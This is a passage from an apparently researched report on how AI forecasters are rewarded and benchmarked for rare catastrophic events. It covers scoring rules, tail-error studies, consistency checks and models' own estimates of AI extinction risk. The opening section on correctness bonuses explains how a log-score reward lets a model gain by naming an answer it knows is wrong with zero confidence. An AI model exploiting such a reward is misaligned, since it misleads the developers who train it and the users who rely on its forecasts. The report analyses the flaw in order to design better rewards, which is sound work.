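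### Bonuses for correct answers

Some questions, such as who will become the next prime minister of Ukraine, ask for a name or a number instead of a yes or no. The model gives an answer and its confidence that the answer is right. Developers often want to reward both, so they apply a scoring rule to the confidence and add a bonus if the answer is correct.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prove that this works with the Brier score but can fail with the log score. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right, and the model honestly reports p as its confidence. With a bonus of 1, the expected total under the Brier score is

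p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Under the log score, the expected total is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which first falls and then rises:

| Chance that the answer is right | Bonus plus Brier score | Bonus plus log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
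| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Suppose a model gets one point for a correct answer, plus the log score (using natural logs) of its stated confidence. If its best guess at the next prime minister has a 50% chance of being right, and it reports that confidence, its expected total is −0.19. It would do better to give an answer it knows is wrong, such as Napoleon, with 0% confidence, for a total of zero. The same holds whenever its best guess has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

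With the log score, a larger bonus doesn't fully solve the problem. As p rises from zero, the expected log score at first falls, and its slope gets steeper without limit as p approaches zero. So for any fixed bonus, there is a range of small probabilities where a less likely answer gets a higher expected reward. A bonus of 1 is enough for the Brier score because its expected value never falls by more than 1 per unit of p. Clipping the log score at 0.1% and 99.9% limits its slope to about 6.9, so a bonus of 7 would then work.

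Damani and colleagues tested models on trivia-style questions that required combining several facts. The model trained with both the correctness bonus and the Brier score answered 62.1% correctly, compared with 63.0% for the one trained on correctness alone. But the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points with the combined reward and 37 points with correctness alone.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that even this combination may not reward unlikely answers enough. They trained models on about 52,000 open-ended questions generated from news articles. Rewarding only accuracy hurt calibration. Rewarding only what they call the Brier score, which already includes an accuracy bonus of 1, hurt exploration on hard questions. They got better results by adding a second accuracy bonus.

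With a confidence of q, a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², a difference of 2q. If the model names an unlikely candidate with 1% confidence, being right earns it only 0.02 more than being wrong. Such a small difference probably does little to reinforce the reasoning that found the right candidate. The second bonus raises the difference to 1.02. Chandak and colleagues note that foresight often lies in predicting the unexpected, so the size of the difference matters for imagining new kinds of disaster as well as for naming politicians.

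Such bonuses do not make a model's probability estimate more accurate when the question already names the disaster. On a yes-or-no question, a model that estimates 1% and one that estimates 0.01% will both answer "no" and receive the same bonus.

### Testing tail estimates directly

A better experiment would use questions with known probabilities, from 10% down to perhaps 1 in 100,000. Researchers could build simulations of epidemics, bank failures or power cuts, run each one millions of times to find the true probability of a disaster, and describe the starting situation to a model in words. They would then train copies of the model with different rewards and compare the copies' forecasts for new situations.

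The most useful rewards to compare would be the Brier score, a log score clipped at one in a million or lower, and a beta rule with α below 1. Some copies of the forecaster should train with the division by the spread and others without it, to measure how much it harms estimates of small probabilities. Some should also train on outcomes and others on the known probabilities. Judging by the three-seed check, each version should have at least three runs, and preferably more.

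The training set would have to be large. If all 7,076 of Turtel and colleagues' training questions had been about events with a 0.1% probability, only about seven of those events would have happened. A simulation can easily supply hundreds of thousands of outcomes. The model would also need to vary its answers at small probabilities, which might require asking it for "1 in X" instead of a percentage.

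Because the true probabilities are known, the researchers could measure how many times too high or too low each test forecast was, instead of judging it by outcomes. They could report the errors separately for probabilities of 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on, since an average over all questions would hide important differences between these levels.

The reward that works best in simulations might not work best in the real world, so the researchers could also test rewards on real but fairly common disasters, such as earthquakes in particular regions. Even for events with a 1% chance, they would need about a thousand questions. If the same reward worked best in both, developers would have some reason to use it for events too rare to test.

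## Do current tests of AI forecasters catch errors in the tail?

The main forecasting tests reveal little about tail estimates. AI forecasters now do about as well as skilled humans on these tests, but a model could rank near the top and still be badly wrong about rare events. In one study, more capable models made worse long-range forecasts of fast-growing quantities, and yes-or-no questions didn't reveal the problem.

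### Level with the professionals

Metaculus runs regular contests in which developers enter bots for a share of $175,000 a year, and its hand-picked Pro Forecasters answer some of the same questions (Metaculus' *FutureEval*). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The gap was 1.25 points in the spring and 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot.

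On ForecastBench, several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment, which has a stake in the argument because it sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It says language models haven't equalled superforecasters in its client work, though it admits that the sample is small. It also points out that Metaculus's contest questions are all short-term.

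Even a clear win in these contests would be weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. Metaculus's points are 100 times the difference in log scores. A team that gave a disaster a 0.1% chance gains 0.9 points on a team that said 1% if the disaster doesn't happen, but loses 230 points to it if the disaster does. Over 100 questions, that one event would change the average gap by 2.3 points, about nine times the Pros' lead in the summer.

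### A good score without any insight

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, show how well a forecaster can score while ignoring the questions. They gave six language models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, without web search or any other context. For comparison, they scored a constant forecast equal to the share of questions that resolved "yes". These are the Brier scores on the later questions, which resolved after June 2025:

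| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Four Claude models | 0.183 to 0.192 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.210 |
| The base rate every time | 0.216 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.234 |

The Claude models improved on the constant forecast by only 11% to 15%, and the smallest model did worse than that forecast. The constant forecast benefited somewhat from hindsight. The models would probably have done better with web search, and stronger ones have come out since. But without the base rate for comparison, a score of 0.21 would look clearly better than the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%.

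Raw scores look better (lower) when events are rarer. If every question had a 1% base rate, always saying 1% would score 0.0099 and always saying zero would score 0.01. Both scores are about one-eighteenth of the best Claude model's score, and neither takes any skill to achieve.

Counts of the rare-event questions in these benchmarks are hard to find. A base-rate score of 0.216 implies that the answers split about 32% to 68%, so the questions can't all have concerned rare events, but it doesn't show how many did. If a tenth of the questions had concerned 1% risks, forecasting 0% instead of 1% on all of them would worsen a model's expected average score by 0.00001, while the best and worst Claude models were 0.009 apart.

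ForecastBench has the same weakness. It uses yes-or-no questions, some from prediction platforms and others generated from data on subjects such as conflict and the economy. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a forecaster on eight weeks of these questions, including 243 from prediction platforms. Even if all 243 had been about events with a 1% chance, only two or three would have happened, too few to distinguish a forecaster who said 1% from one who said 0.1%.

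### More capable models, worse long-range forecasts

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested about 30 language models directly for tail errors. Nearly all the models scored between 114 and 155 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

Their first test used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game about building empires. The researchers let AI players compete, froze each game partway through and gave the models a written report on the game so far. The models then forecast quantities such as an empire's treasury, territory and population at seven later points, giving five percentiles for each, from the 10th to the 90th. The researchers scored these forecasts with the CRPS, which adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold.

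More capable models tended to forecast more accurately at the shortest horizon (correlation +0.67) but less accurately at the longest (−0.42, 95% confidence interval −0.72 to −0.02). On yes-or-no questions about the same worlds, scored with the Brier score, the correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.45.

The wording of the questions didn't cause this reversal. For the four quantities that often fell during a game, the researchers converted each set of percentiles into a yes-or-no forecast of whether the outcome would exceed a typical value. More capable models did better on the Brier scores of these forecasts (correlation +0.50) but worse on the CRPS of the original answers (−0.51). A benchmark that used only the Brier score would have missed the worse CRPS results.

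Merrill and colleagues suspected that the problem came from rapid growth that later stops. To test this, they simulated 50 epidemics in which cases rose faster and faster until a public-health measure cut transmission. The models received 60 days of rising numbers, unlabeled, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. A control test used numbers that rose in a straight line before a sudden drop. More capable models did worse on the epidemics but better on the control, so a sudden drop alone wasn't enough to cause the problem.

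The researchers then turned to real data. For measles, they used every US season from 1928 to 1962 with good enough records, which gave 1,339 combinations of state and season. The models saw 12 weeks of case counts and forecast up to 20 weeks ahead. The table gives the correlation between capability and accuracy under the CRPS, where a negative number means that more capable models did worse:

| Data | Correlation |
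|---|---|
| Game worlds, longest horizon | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth with a sudden drop | +0.61 |
| Measles, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| Measles, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities after 2005 | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 episodes of hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| Recent US influenza seasons | +0.14 |

The measles test is the most useful of the real-world tests, because the researchers didn't select seasons by how they turned out. They chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data knowing that the trend had broken, so those results can't show how often models would fail in ordinary use. The influenza result was not statistically significant, and the researchers attribute the lack of a reversal to flu's milder growth.

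### Why the 90th percentile cost so much

The more capable models detected accelerating growth and extrapolated it, which raised their 90th percentiles but barely moved their 10th. When growth stopped, some of these upper estimates were far too high.

The CRPS is closely related to a simpler score for single percentiles, called the pinball loss. For a 90th percentile, the loss is 0.9 times the gap if the outcome is above the forecast and 0.1 times the gap if it is below. Suppose one model gives 2,000 cases as its 90th percentile and another gives 100,000:

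| Actual cases | Loss for a forecast of 2,000 | Loss for a forecast of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 150 | 9,950 |
| 5,000 | 2,700 | 9,500 |
| 50,000 | 43,200 | 5,000 |

The higher forecast does better only if the epidemic becomes very large.

The models' upper tails were not generally too high. A well-calibrated 90th percentile should exceed the outcome 90% of the time, but on average the models' 90th percentiles exceeded it only 61% of the time in the game worlds at the longest horizon, and 21% of the time for measles 16 weeks ahead. The more capable models came closer to 90% but had worse scores.

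The example with 2,000 and 100,000 cases shows how both can be true. Suppose 70% of epidemics reach 500 cases and the rest reach 5,000. The forecast of 2,000 is then above the outcome 70% of the time, and the forecast of 100,000 is always above it. The higher forecast is closer to the 90% target, but its average loss is 9,815, compared with 915 for the lower one. Scoring the logarithm of the number of cases would reduce the influence of such large misses and might change the ranking, but Merrill and colleagues regard the size of these misses as the failure that a score should capture.

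Telling the models what the numbers represented had mixed results. When the researchers named the country and start date for COVID-19, the correlation went from −0.49 to +0.39, so the more capable models became the better forecasters. Naming the subject also helped with house prices and measles, but it made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models knew about those crises. When asked directly, four of them correctly identified the episodes in 46 of 48 questions. While forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise them, but it followed the trend anyway, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

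Training may contribute too. The researchers compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 before and after post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant. Both greater size and post-training made the long-range epidemic forecasts worse. Post-training increased the error at least tenfold on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. Since post-training has many parts, the comparison doesn't show whether a particular reward caused the increase.

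### From measles to catastrophes

The study is good evidence that a single yes-or-no score can hide serious errors about extremes, but much weaker evidence about whether AI models overstate or understate the risk of a catastrophe. The worst errors came from projecting past growth too far ahead, which might lead a model to overestimate deaths in a pandemic. A model could underestimate a danger that comes without warning, because there would be no growth to project.

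A 90th percentile is also far less extreme than a 1-in-1,000 event. Two models could give the same 90th percentile for deaths and differ a thousandfold on the chance of ten times that many deaths. Even the measles data, with 1,339 seasons, couldn't show which model was right, because a correct 1-in-1,000 level would be exceeded only about once.

The models tested were well behind those available in late 2026. The most capable of them scored 155 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while the leader in November, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 174. Most of the tests on real data also limited the models' reasoning to the lowest setting. More reasoning may not fix the problem, since the reversal in the game worlds was somewhat stronger among the 11 models that reasoned by default. Repeating the tests with current models could show whether the problem persists.

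Merrill and colleagues recommend that benchmarks use the CRPS, the log score or Brier scores at several high thresholds. Their employer, the Forecasting Research Institute, planned to add percentile questions to ForecastBench in autumn 2026. These should help catch errors around the 90th percentile, but a mistake in the far tail can still have very little effect on the CRPS.

### Checking forecasts against each other

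Some errors can be found before the outcome is known. Suppose a model says in one chat that there is a 0.1% chance that AI kills at least 10% of humanity by 2050, and in another that there is a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2050. Extinction would also kill at least 10% of humanity, so the second probability should not be higher than the first, and at least one of the forecasts must be wrong.

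Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, developed ten checks of this kind. They measure a contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's forecasts, in a market where payments follow the log score. If a is the probability of extinction and b is the lower probability of the wider catastrophe, their definition gives a guaranteed profit of

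−2 ln(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b))).

They count a contradiction as a failure if the profit is at least 0.01, which is roughly the profit when a model gives the same event a 50% chance in one chat and 60% in another. The catastrophe example gives only 0.005, so it would pass, although the two forecasts differ by a factor of ten in the wrong direction. Almost any contradiction between two probabilities below 1% would also pass. Some tolerance is sensible because a model's answers vary between attempts, but anyone testing forecasts of catastrophes should average repeated answers and set a stricter limit.

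Such checks are harder to pass when the tester asks the related questions in separate chats, because the model can't adjust its second answer to fit the first. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that probabilities from separate chats broke basic rules more than half the time for most combinations of model and rule. When they asked the questions in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 in one case out of 30. This difference may help explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found most models reliable on nested and mutually exclusive events.

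Consistent forecasts can still be wrong. A model that gives every catastrophe a 0% chance, and its absence 100%, is perfectly consistent. Paleka and colleagues found that forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was as high as 0.92 for one check on conditional probabilities, but some other checks had almost no relationship with accuracy. Making a model more consistent on particular checks didn't reliably make it more accurate. The researchers also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so testers can compare models before the answers are known.

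Yuan and colleagues improved both consistency and accuracy by training a small model to read a GPT-5.1 forecaster's reasoning on several related questions and revise the answers together. This cut contradictions by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, compared with only 2.7% when the small model couldn't see the reasoning. In the catastrophe example, logic alone can't determine whether to raise the 0.1% or lower the 1%, but the reasoning might show that the forecaster had overlooked something in one of its answers.

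### AI models' own estimates of AI risk

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. An earlier survey had put the same question to AI researchers:

| | 241 AI models | 1,321 AI researchers |
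|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

The median is higher than the 6% that four models gave for an AI catastrophe by 2050 on the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard, but the questions differ. Kauk's question has no deadline and counts a permanent loss of power even if nobody dies.

The models' agreement is poor evidence that 10% is right, because they learned from much of the same text, including published surveys of experts. Their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like in 18% of cases. Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers trained the models. Newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones did, but they didn't give higher estimates on average.

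More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Perhaps the more capable models understand the danger better, but they may also have learned from different sources or been trained differently. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers leave published estimates out of the training data.

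Kauk used a single English prompt that asked for a number between 0 and 1. College graduates gave far lower estimates of extinction risk when researchers asked for "1 in X" and showed them examples of other small risks. Giving that version to the same 241 models would show whether their 10% estimate also depends on the wording.
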